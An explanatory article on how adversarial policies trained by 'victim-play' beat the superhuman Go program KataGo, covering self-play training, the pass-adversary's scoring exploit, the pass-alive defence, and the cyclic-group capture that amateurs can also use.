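# Why self-play Go programs that beat champions lose to simple cyclic attacks

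## How do Go programs learn the game by playing themselves?

Go is a board game in which two players each try to surround more of the board than the other. Computers played it badly for decades, but in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first trained on records of human games. Its successors instead started with only the rules, played random moves at first, and improved by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. David Wu used self-play to build KataGo, which he described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo is now the strongest open-source Go program, and professional players commonly use it for analysis.

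*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. It wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo outplays every human, but it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a cyclic group (a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop around other stones), then surrounds and captures that group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. People have since learned to play this attack themselves. Understanding it requires a few rules of Go and some knowledge of how self-play affects a neural network.

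### The rules

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, Black first. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a connected group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is. The survival of a forty-stone group can therefore depend on a single count of liberties, which may lie at opposite ends of the board.

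An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if the stone fills the group's last liberty and captures it, so an attacker must fill every outside liberty before filling a group's only eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because no single move fills both, and players call it alive. Go programmers call a group pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with an unlimited run of consecutive moves, and an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 identifies such groups exactly. A group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it captures one of the groups around it. When two such groups hem each other in, they are in a capturing race, which the side with more liberties normally wins, and beginners learn to work out the result by counting.

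In a ko, the two sides could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants the stone back must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer, so a threat in one corner can decide a ko fight in another. A ladder is a chase in which a group with one liberty extends to gain a second and the attacker takes one away. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until it meets the edge or a stone that helps the fleeing group. A ladder may run for dozens of moves, but a novice can follow it because every move is forced.

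The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring that programs use, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second. The half point prevents ties.

Amateurs progress from about 30 kyu, the rank of a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A gap of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before White's first move. The usual maximum is nine. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional with nine handicap stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

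### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training loop that nearly all later programs copy. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone.

The program is built around one neural network, which takes in the stones on the board and the recent moves and produces two outputs. The policy output gives every legal move, including the pass, a probability that indicates how promising it looks. The value output is a single number that estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Many authors call these the policy network and the value network, even where the two share almost all their parts. Before training, both outputs are effectively random.

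The program chooses its move by running a tree search instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search looks ahead from the current position, which is the root of the tree, and each move leads to a branch. One step of the search is called a visit. The program starts at the root and picks a move at each position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it once, and stores the two outputs. Then it goes back up the path and updates the average value and visit count of every move along the way. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 visits for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.

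Everything depends on how the walk picks a move, and the rule for that is PUCT. In the form that Wu gives for KataGo, the walk takes the candidate move $c$ with the highest

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions the search has reached through $c$, from the viewpoint of the player to move. $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy output gives to $c$. $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$ so far, and the sum under the root is the total number of visits to all candidate moves $c'$ in that position. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of the second term. This term is a bonus for promising moves with few visits, since it grows with the policy's probability for a move and shrinks with each visit to it. The search follows the policy early on, when the bonus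 dominates, and later relies mainly on the average value.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly this rule concentrates the search. Suppose a position has had 400 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.5 and 299 visits, so its bonus is 1.1 × 0.6 × 20 / 300 = 0.044 and its total is 0.544. Move B has a probability of 0.01 and one visit, which returned a value of 0.2, so its bonus is 1.1 × 0.01 × 20 / 2 = 0.11 and its total is 0.31. The next visit goes to A. If nothing else changes and A keeps about three quarters of the visits, B gets its second visit only after the position has had about 3,300. This saves visits when the value of 0.2 is right, but a search of 1,000 visits will not correct that value if it is wrong.

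Once the search has used all its visits, the program gives each move a probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the move's visit count and $\tau$ is a temperature. A lower temperature makes the most visited move dominate more. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picked its move at random according to these probabilities to keep the games varied. After that, it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the policy at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that every legal move had some chance of being tried.

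The search probabilities, which Silver and colleagues write as $\pi$, usually pick much stronger moves than the raw policy $p$ that guided the search. This is what makes the loop turn. The program plays a game against itself, searching at every move, and the rules declare a winner, $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

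The first term pulls the value output $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards the search probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small to prevent overfitting. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better targets. Every 1,000 training steps, the DeepMind team played the new version against the best one so far for 400 games. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it took over generating the self-play games.

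According to Silver and colleagues, humans supply only the rules, a scoring method, an input with the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original. The training data includes no human games. Every position in it comes from a game in which both sides played like the current network, so the value output learns to predict who wins when such players meet.

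### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Chess programmers had long written rules for what makes a position good. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning, at first from databases of games. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. A separate value network learned to predict who would win when that policy played itself. The first version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a larger one beat Lee Sedol five months later.

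DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. After 36 hours of self-play it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A network of the same design that learned from human games played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained in a longer, 40-day run won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used nearly the same algorithm but had begun with human games and hand-written features. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the gain to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge."

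AlphaGo Zero worked out openings, life and death, and ko by itself, and it came to prefer corner sequences that no professional had known. It learned ladders, which are among the first things people are taught, surprisingly late in its training. Self-play therefore does not acquire concepts in order of their difficulty for people.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed most of what was still particular to Go. AlphaZero made no use of the board's symmetries and updated a single network continually, without the 55% test. Starting from random play, it reached a superhuman level in each of chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, and in Go it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The paper also explains why Go suits convolutional networks, which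 all these programs use. Such a network applies the same small filters everywhere on the board, and Go's rules are the same everywhere and concern adjacent points. Liberties are local in that sense, but the total number of liberties of a long group depends on points that may be far apart.

DeepMind released neither program, and others set out to reproduce them. Leela Zero, an online project, did so over several years using distributed computers. Facebook's ELF OpenGo took about two weeks on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Researchers in this field measure computation in V100 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one of these chips running for a day. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

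KataGo follows the same loop but, by Wu's estimate, used about one-fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo did. Its main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting program beat ELF in 239 of 400 games with equal search. Several changes account for the saving, and three of them affect what the network can detect and learn.

Each self-play game gives the value output only one result to learn from, so it needs many games, whereas the policy needs deep searches. KataGo therefore searched fully (600 visits, later 1,000) on a quarter of its turns and quickly (100 visits, later 200) on the rest, and recorded only the full searches for training.

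Wu also forced the search to look at moves that the formula would give too few visits. In informal tests, he had seen that even a good move, if tried because of the added noise, might get a poor first evaluation and then no further visits, as in the invented case above. KataGo's training search therefore gives each move tried at the root at least $\sqrt{2\,P(c)\sum N}$ visits, which for move B would be three out of 400. Afterwards it deletes the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out well. This is at best a partial fix, since it applies only at the root and gives an improbable move very few visits.

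The third change was to the network's layers, inputs and training targets. A convolutional layer covers only a small neighbourhood around each point, so Wu added layers that compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point. He also trained the network to predict the final score and which side would own each point, as well as the winner. When a game goes wrong in one corner, the result alone doesn't show where, but the ownership target locates the error in that corner. In shorter test runs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets, and about 1.6 times as long without the board-wide layers. A few hand-coded inputs, including markers for ladders and for stones with one, two or three liberties, also helped. KataGo therefore didn't learn entirely from scratch, though it started from random play and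 used no human games.

### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues attacked a later and much larger network. They estimate that training it took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days and 56.6 million games, with volunteers supplying much of the computing. To compare it with human players, they used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The best human was rated 3,845 when they wrote.

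| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search (best move of the policy output) | about 2,740 | weak professional |
| 8 | about 3,060 | within the world's top 500 |
| above 128 | not stated | superhuman |
| 512 | about 4,500 | over 600 points above the best human |
| 4,096 | not stated | much stronger than the best human |

These figures are inferred through a chain of comparisons, since nobody has run the matches against people. Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record at 80,000 visits per move. They took that record to mean at least a 90% chance of beating the strongest living player, which puts ELF some 400 points above that player. From ELF they estimated the strength of the KataGo of the 19-day run, then of the same program with 1,600 visits, and finally of the newer network without search, which won 27 of 3,200 games against the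 1,600-visit program. They acknowledge that 20 straight wins support, at 95% confidence, only a win rate of at least about 83%. Using 83% instead of 90% lowers every estimate by some 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits is still more than 500 points above any human.

The estimate of the network's strength without search is less certain. Wang and colleagues at one point call the bare network competitive with top professionals, but their own estimate does not support this. On the online server KGS, bots running a nearly identical network without search ranked 31st to 35th, among some of Europe's hundred best players. The network alone seems about as strong as a weak professional, which is remarkable for a program that does not look ahead at all.

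The whole chain also depends on strength being transitive, meaning that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X beats Z by the margin the ratings predict. This holds well enough among ordinary players. But an opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs has no sensible Elo rating, so its success against KataGo needs a different measure.

Exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent of a given player does better against that player than perfect play guarantees. If $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of an opponent $\sigma$ against a fixed player $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the result when both sides play perfectly, then the exploitability of $\pi$ is $\max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi) - v^*$. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock has the maximum exploitability, because paper wins every round, while a player who chooses evenly at random has none. Perfect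 play in Go would also have none, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such play, which is one reason to expect self-trained programs to be hard to exploit. Nobody can compute the exact figure for a real Go program, because the game has around $10^{172}$ positions and finding the best opponent would mean solving it. However, the average result of any particular opponent gives a lower bound. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent that wins 97% of its games, with the colours shared evenly, averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. Perfect play by both sides would average 0, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Finding out how exploitable KataGo is therefore requires building an opponent to exploit it.

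## How was an opponent trained to beat KataGo?

Researchers had already trained opponents of this kind, but only against weaker players. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and five co-authors attacked simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play. They froze the network controlling one robot, the victim, and trained a second network, the adversary, purely to beat it. This worked, but the victims performed well below human level, and in such physical contests an adversary can often win by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. It was unclear whether self-play also leaves such weaknesses in strong players. Gleave, Tony Wang and nine colleagues chose Go to find out because KataGo was already stronger than any human.

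The idea came partly from a position that one of them, Michael Dennis, built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones next to a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black must join those two immediately. If White plays elsewhere, Black can join any two. Once the columns form one wall, Black captures the white group. A beginner can do this, but when KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo fails because Black has to answer correctly every time over a long stretch of play.

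A hand-built position may never come up in a real game, though, since KataGo might not let an opponent reach it. The same doubt applies to *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), which tests Go programs by inserting extra moves into a game. Wang and colleagues took on the harder task of training an adversary to start from an empty board and win by legal moves alone while KataGo played against it.

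### What the attacker can do

The adversary plays one side of an ordinary game. It can place a stone or pass, but it can't alter the board or the input to KataGo's network. Its one advantage is that it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, though it can't inspect the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, whether open-source or commercial, has it. The team also assumed that KataGo stays fixed, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

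Even so, success was far from certain. If self-play had brought KataGo close to perfect play, no opponent could have gained more than a small margin against it. A winning strategy might also have existed but taken too much compute to find, since tens of millions of self-play games had not turned one up. The team therefore tracked the compute used to train the adversary as well as its win rate. Otherwise, training a copy of KataGo for longer could have counted as an attack.

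### Victim-play

The adversary learns through the same loop as KataGo, with its own network and search, but it plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this method victim-play. The training data includes only positions in which the adversary is to move. If it also included KataGo's turns, the adversary would learn to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network under attack, and needs about 1/48 as much computation per evaluation. It starts with random parameters, partly because gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also saw this as an advantage because a network trained from scratch is more likely to explore odd strategies, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a slightly better KataGo.

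Random play loses to KataGo every time, and a program that always loses can't learn from the results which of its moves were better. The team therefore kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final score and the ownership of each point, so that the adversary could learn even from lost games. They also trained it against a series of gradually harder opponents, called a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks saved at many points during its training, known as checkpoints. The adversary first played an early checkpoint and moved on to a later one when it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, the team could make the opponent harder still by giving KataGo more visits per move.

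### Adversarial MCTS

The search also had to change. Go programs use a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In self-play, the program can reasonably use its own network to predict the opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. In victim-play, the opponent is a different program, so these predictions are wrong and cause the search to miss the moves that the adversary needs to find.

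Suppose the adversary considers setting a trap that wins if KataGo plays elsewhere and loses if KataGo answers at one particular point. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose its best reply. Once it has found the right answer to the trap, it visits that answer more and more, the average value falls towards −1, and the search drops the idea. But suppose KataGo's policy gives the right answer a probability of only 2%. Against this particular opponent, the trap has an average value of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, which makes it an excellent move. (These numbers are invented.)

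Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS, uses the real opponent in the search. In its basic version, A-MCTS-S (S for sample), the search runs KataGo's network whenever it reaches a position where KataGo is to move, and draws the reply at random from KataGo's policy output. Where the adversary is to move, the search uses the PUCT rule from the previous section with altered counts and averages:

$$N_A(c) = \sum_{x \in T(c)} w(x), \qquad V_A(c) = \frac{1}{N_A(c)}\sum_{x \in T(c)} w(x)\,v(x)$$

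Here $T(c)$ is the set of positions that the search has reached through move $c$, and $v(x)$ is the value of position $x$ for the adversary. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move at $x$ or the game has ended there, and 0 if KataGo is to move. The search therefore uses the adversary's value output only for the kind of position it has trained on.

A-MCTS-S predicts KataGo's play imperfectly even when KataGo doesn't search. KataGo evaluates several of the eight rotated and mirrored versions of the current position and averages the results. A-MCTS-S++ includes this step, but A-MCTS-S skips it because it would take up to eight times as much compute per prediction.

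Both versions treat KataGo as if it played straight from its policy output, so they underestimate it when it searches. A-MCTS-R (R for recursive) corrects this by running a complete KataGo search at every position in the adversary's tree where KataGo is to move. The computation grows with the number of visits KataGo makes. If the adversary makes 200 visits and KataGo makes 64, about half the adversary's visits require a simulated search, for a total of 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 network evaluations per move. If KataGo makes 4,096 visits, the total is about 410,000. Wang and colleagues used A-MCTS-R mainly to see how much a better model of the opponent could help. They also proposed fine-tuning a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves against the adversary, which takes less computation but requires access to the parameters.

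Predicting KataGo's moves more accurately helps the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied 50 games between an A-MCTS-S++ adversary and KataGo at a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine, five of them after blundering in a winning position. The team returned to the last winning position in each of those five games and let A-MCTS-R choose the move. It found the right move in two of the five with 10 simulated KataGo visits, in four with 10,000, and in all five with 100,000. Some of the adversary's defeats therefore came from its poor model of KataGo and aren't evidence that KataGo detected the threat.

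Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had already used the central idea, searching with the opponent's own policy, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They used search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response, so that they could estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Their estimates converged to the true value in small games, and in large games their method learned to exploit both weak and strong players, including an AlphaZero agent. Wang and colleagues say their own method is no major conceptual advance on this. They added the recursive search and a curriculum that runs through old checkpoints as well as search depth.

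The larger difference is in how certain the victim's strength is. The AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked, playing at 800 visits, has never faced a human or KataGo, and DeepMind has not released it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with three opponents of known strength. Its results against the old program GnuGo suggest that it would rank in the world's top 300, while those against the stronger program Pachi suggest a level between the top 100 and nearly that of the best human. A chain of comparisons through the AlphaGo programs puts it slightly above Lee Sedol. These estimates span more than 600 Elo points, so it is unclear whether the replica was superhuman.

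### The pass-adversary

Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against KataGo playing without search. The training had six steps, with opponents ranging from a checkpoint about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the newest network with a reliable rating. It took about 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The best version of the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest network.

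The adversary that Wang and colleagues call the pass-adversary claims one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and then places a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but at some point it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on points.

The opponent wins because of how computers score a finished game. Under Tromp-Taylor, the standard ruleset for computer Go, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. KataGo's version of the rules first removes stones that are certain to be dead, but only where the surrounding stones are pass-alive, and stones that surround an area loosely don't qualify.

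In a simplified example, suppose Black holds a corner worth 70 points, and 50 White stones loosely surround the remaining 241 intersections. If those 241 are all empty when both players pass, White has 291 points plus komi and wins easily. If one of them holds a doomed Black stone, the other 240 touch both colours and count for neither player, so Black wins 71 to 57.5, including 7.5 points of komi for White. White could avoid this loss by spending a few moves capturing the stone before passing.

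Wang and colleagues checked what KataGo's network estimated at this moment in 250 games played without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and, on average, predicted a win by 134.5 points. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true rate of 98.8%, so a network can learn to judge these endings. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network had not learned to do this because self-play produces few such games.

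The attack fails against even a little search. With A-MCTS-S, it won only 15.3% of games when KataGo made 8 visits per move. A-MCTS-R raised this to 87.8%, but won just 8% at 16 visits. This is probably because a short search can look two passes ahead, where the game is over and the search uses the actual score instead of the network's estimate. The first version of the paper described a stronger attack, which won 54% of games against KataGo at 64 visits when the adversary made 4,096. The lower figures above come from later repeat tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

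The pass-adversary's play looks so simple that the team tried to script it. They wrote programs that play random moves anywhere, random moves along the edge, or moves that spiral around the edge, and one that copies KataGo's moves in mirror image. The edge program did best, winning 45% of games as White against the newest network without search. None of the scripts did well once KataGo used four visits of search. Nearly all their wins depended on komi, whereas the trained adversary wins with either colour and often by more than 50 points. The older checkpoint at the start of the curriculum, playing without search, lost every game to the edge program and the random program.

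One author, a player weaker than 20 kyu, also tried the trick by hand. He failed against KataGo with the settings used in the experiments. He beat a KataGo bot ranked 8 dan on the KGS server by 18.5 points, but that bot had an option switched on that makes KataGo more likely to pass.

### The rules dispute and the defence

Some Go players did not accept this as a real defeat of KataGo. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and they can play on if they disagree. By that standard, KataGo had won these games by a huge margin, and the adversary had merely exploited a scoring convention for computers.

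The team replied that KataGo has no notion of how people score a game, that it had trained under several rulesets and most often under this one, and that its safety under human rules was largely luck. This is a fair answer about the network, because KataGo was playing to win under these rules and its estimate of the result was badly wrong. But the attack did not show that KataGo misjudges anything a Go player would care about, since the stones it left on the board really were dead.

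The team then blocked this trick with a pass-alive defence, which uses Benson's algorithm to let KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. A later refinement also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it might otherwise fill its own liberties. With this defence, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the pass-adversary without using search, which confirmed that the early pass had caused the losses.

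A drawback of the defence is that KataGo now plays on long after the result is clear. The average length of its games against the pass-adversary rose from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game. The defence also relies on knowledge of Go that people wrote into the program, which AlphaGo Zero and its successors had tried to do without.

The defense even created a new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties in such a way that whoever plays there first loses their stones. Players call this a seki, and both sides leave it alone. In one position from the paper, the ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version isn't allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of from random parameters. The adversary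 learned to set up such positions repeatedly, and it beat the defended program but lost to the ordinary one.

### The cyclic-adversary

For the main attack, Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from random parameters against the defended KataGo. FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, explains on its website *Adversarial policies in Go* that the defence was meant to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack."

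The curriculum for this run had 28 steps. The adversary began with a very early checkpoint that was as small as its own network, and worked through ten more until it reached the newest network without search. KataGo then got 2 visits per move, and this number doubled at each step up to 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before it could move on.

Pelrine's analysis of sample games shows that the attack changed during training. At first the adversary beat the weakest checkpoint with no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the newest network without search by getting it to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by many small capturing fights. It still lost almost every game against KataGo with 4,096 visits. After about 270 million steps, it mostly captured cyclic groups. It didn't begin to win regularly against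 KataGo with a lot of search until about 500 million steps.

| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo version in training | ordinary, no search | defended, no search to 131,072 visits |
| Training games | about 92,000 | about 1,010,000 |
| Training cost in V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 |
| Share of KataGo's training cost | 0.13% | 14% |
| Wins against ordinary KataGo, no search | 1,047 of 1,048 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
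| Wins against ordinary KataGo, 4,096 visits | fails from about 32 visits | 973 of 1,000 |
| Wins against defended KataGo | 0 of 1,600 (no search) | 95.7% (4,096 visits) |

The cyclic-adversary makes 600 visits per move, about a seventh of what KataGo makes in the 4,096-visit games. It wins slightly more often against the ordinary KataGo, which it never met in training, than against the patched version, so the result doesn't depend on the patch. The result doesn't depend on the scoring rules either, because the adversary captures KataGo's stones, and a human referee would count the game the same way. The adversary's win rate falls when KataGo searches much more deeply, but it still wins most games when KataGo makes ten million visits per move.

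The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin. In the games that FAR AI lists at 4,096 visits, it wins by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses twice, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Wang and colleagues explain that it either captures a very large group or has given up most of the board for nothing.

The 14% figure may overstate the adversary's share of compute, because the estimate of KataGo's training compute is only a lower limit. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo, and most of its compute went to the deep searches that KataGo performed late in the curriculum. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's compute, the adversary was winning 64.6% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days it was winning 94%, and the last thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points.

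### Is the adversary just a better player?

A skeptic could still say that the cyclic-adversary is simply good at Go. KataGo's original 19-day run, which was enough to overtake ELF OpenGo, used about 513 GPU-days, and the cyclic-adversary's training used more than four times as much. With that much compute, a better training method might in principle produce a stronger program than KataGo, which would be an advance in computer Go but not an attack.

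Wang and colleagues tested whether the adversary beats KataGo because it is better at Go in general. They found that amateurs beat the adversary, even though amateurs lose to professionals and professionals lose to KataGo. A player who was better than KataGo in general would also beat the players KataGo beats, so the adversary's wins must come from something particular to KataGo and programs like it.

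Amateurs have beaten the adversaries. FAR AI's *Human games* records that Tony Wang, a Go novice, played each adversary twice and won all four games. He beat the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points, and the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 and 65.5. The team also put the cyclic-adversary on KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games and ended up with a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

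The games against people have one flaw, which the team acknowledges. The adversary's search needs a model of its opponent, and in these games it used KataGo without search instead of a model of human play. Wang and colleagues expect that an accurate model of its human opponents would not have helped much, because the adversary does poorly even against KataGo checkpoints that differ from the one it trained on. The clearest example is the pass-adversary, which won more than 90% of games against the first checkpoint in its curriculum for much of its training, but whose win rate against that checkpoint later fell to about 22% as it specialised in the newest and stronger network. Nobody has tested the team's expectation by giving the adversary a model of human play, but a better model would have to make an enormous difference to turn a 17-kyu player into one that beats professionals.

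Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. On that view, self-play might go round in circles among beginners, with each new strategy beating the last without any overall progress, but comparisons between players as strong as KataGo should be reliable. That may well be true among players who are all trying to play good Go, but the adversary's training rewarded it only for beating KataGo.

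## How does the cyclic attack win a game, and can people use it?

The cyclic-adversary wins with a single large capture that takes most of the game to prepare. Wang and colleagues published one such game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine. In it, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the pass-alive defence enabled, and the adversary plays White.

### One game, from the opening to the capture

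White opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, already estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. The estimate is reasonable at this stage, because a strong human in the same position would also have a large advantage over an equal opponent. White then plays most of its moves on the second and third lines from the edge, which gives it a thin strip of territory along the sides and leaves the centre to Black.

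At move 20 White starts building a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards these stones are dead, because they cannot make two eyes in an area Black controls, and neither player would normally play another move there. The adversary builds such a square in game after game. The team suspects that the low moves elsewhere help, because they make Black so strong in the centre that KataGo often leaves white moves in the centre unanswered.

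White starts to use the dead stones at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it works its way around the black stones that enclose them, while KataGo adds more stones and connects them. This leaves a black group in the top left that forms a closed loop and connects to no other black stones, with white stones both inside and outside it.

The stones inside a ring like this are dead only as long as the ring survives. If the ring doesn't have two eyes and can't escape, it is in a capturing race with the stones inside it. It can still look like the safest group on the board, because it is long, it has many liberties, and the stones inside it seem dead.

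Suppose the black ring has twelve liberties and the white stones inside it have eight. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity no liberty touches both groups.) Black is far ahead and can ignore four white moves against the ring. The ring then has eight liberties, it is Black's turn, and Black can capture the white stones one move before White could capture the ring. If Black ignores a fifth white move, the ring has seven liberties and White wins the race by one move. White still needs seven more moves to capture the ring and nothing on the board looks urgent, so only a player who counts liberties will notice that the game has turned against Black.

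The turning point in the recorded game was move 189. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin by playing at a point the paper marks, but it played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not escape capture. (The commentary attributes move 189 to the adversary in one place, but KataGo was Black, which plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram shows where KataGo should have played.) The game lasted another 109 moves, but Pelrine thinks neither KataGo nor a human in its place could have made up the loss.

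According to the commentary, any human of KataGo's usual strength would find the moves that save the ring trivial, and someone who had played for a few months or less might find them too. They don't require long calculation. When a large group doesn't have two eyes and the opponent has almost surrounded it, the player connects it to a neighbouring group or captures a few of the surrounding stones. Black was so far ahead that even an unnecessary defensive move would not have changed the result.

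The capture decides the game because each black stone that White captures shifts the score by two points if White keeps the area, since Black loses a point and White gains one. In the 4,096-visit game that FAR AI shows move by move on its website, the adversary captured 56 stones and KataGo captured three. Those 56 stones are worth about 112 points, and the white stones inside the ring also come back to life.

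The trap also needs enough space on the board. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 upward, but it builds rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and it beats KataGo at 8,192 visits only on those sizes.

Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost to the 1,600-visit KataGo and found that in every one it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not. This is partly because it models KataGo imperfectly. If KataGo's policy output rarely picks the saving move, the capture appears safe to delay, but KataGo's search then finds that move.

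In the other six games KataGo broke out, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. These moves could mean that KataGo had detected the threat, but Pelrine points out that they are also typical of a player tidying up a won game, so they are weak evidence.

### How the adversary arrived at rings

The adversary did not use the cyclic attack at the start of its training. The team sampled five games against each of four KataGo versions at about every 10% of the training run, some 200 games in all, and Pelrine looked for patterns in how the adversary won. Every win he examined came from a capture that KataGo had misjudged, never from KataGo playing too cautiously and falling behind on points.

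The team defines moves-to-capture as the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. This number was low in the early games, which followed no clear plan. Pelrine concluded that KataGo's early checkpoints, without search, misjudge liberties in many kinds of position.

The adversary's next trap, the large group with few liberties, relied on kos and on single stones in atari, which the opponent can capture on the next move. The decisive mistake was often a connection that looked harmless. Suppose KataGo, playing Black, has a large group with two liberties, and a stone on one of them would link it to another black group. KataGo plays there to keep the groups together, but this leaves the combined group with only one liberty, and White fills it to capture the group.

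In the example from Wang and colleagues, KataGo, playing Black, should have given up a few stones at the bottom to secure its main group. Instead, it made a move that let White capture its entire right side on the next turn. The two sides then played several moves on the left, and KataGo could have used any of its turns there to rescue the group, but it didn't, and White captured everything on the right.

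This version of the attack had two weaknesses. The adversary had to give up most of the board, and the capture usually came right after the mistake, so even a moderate search could find it.

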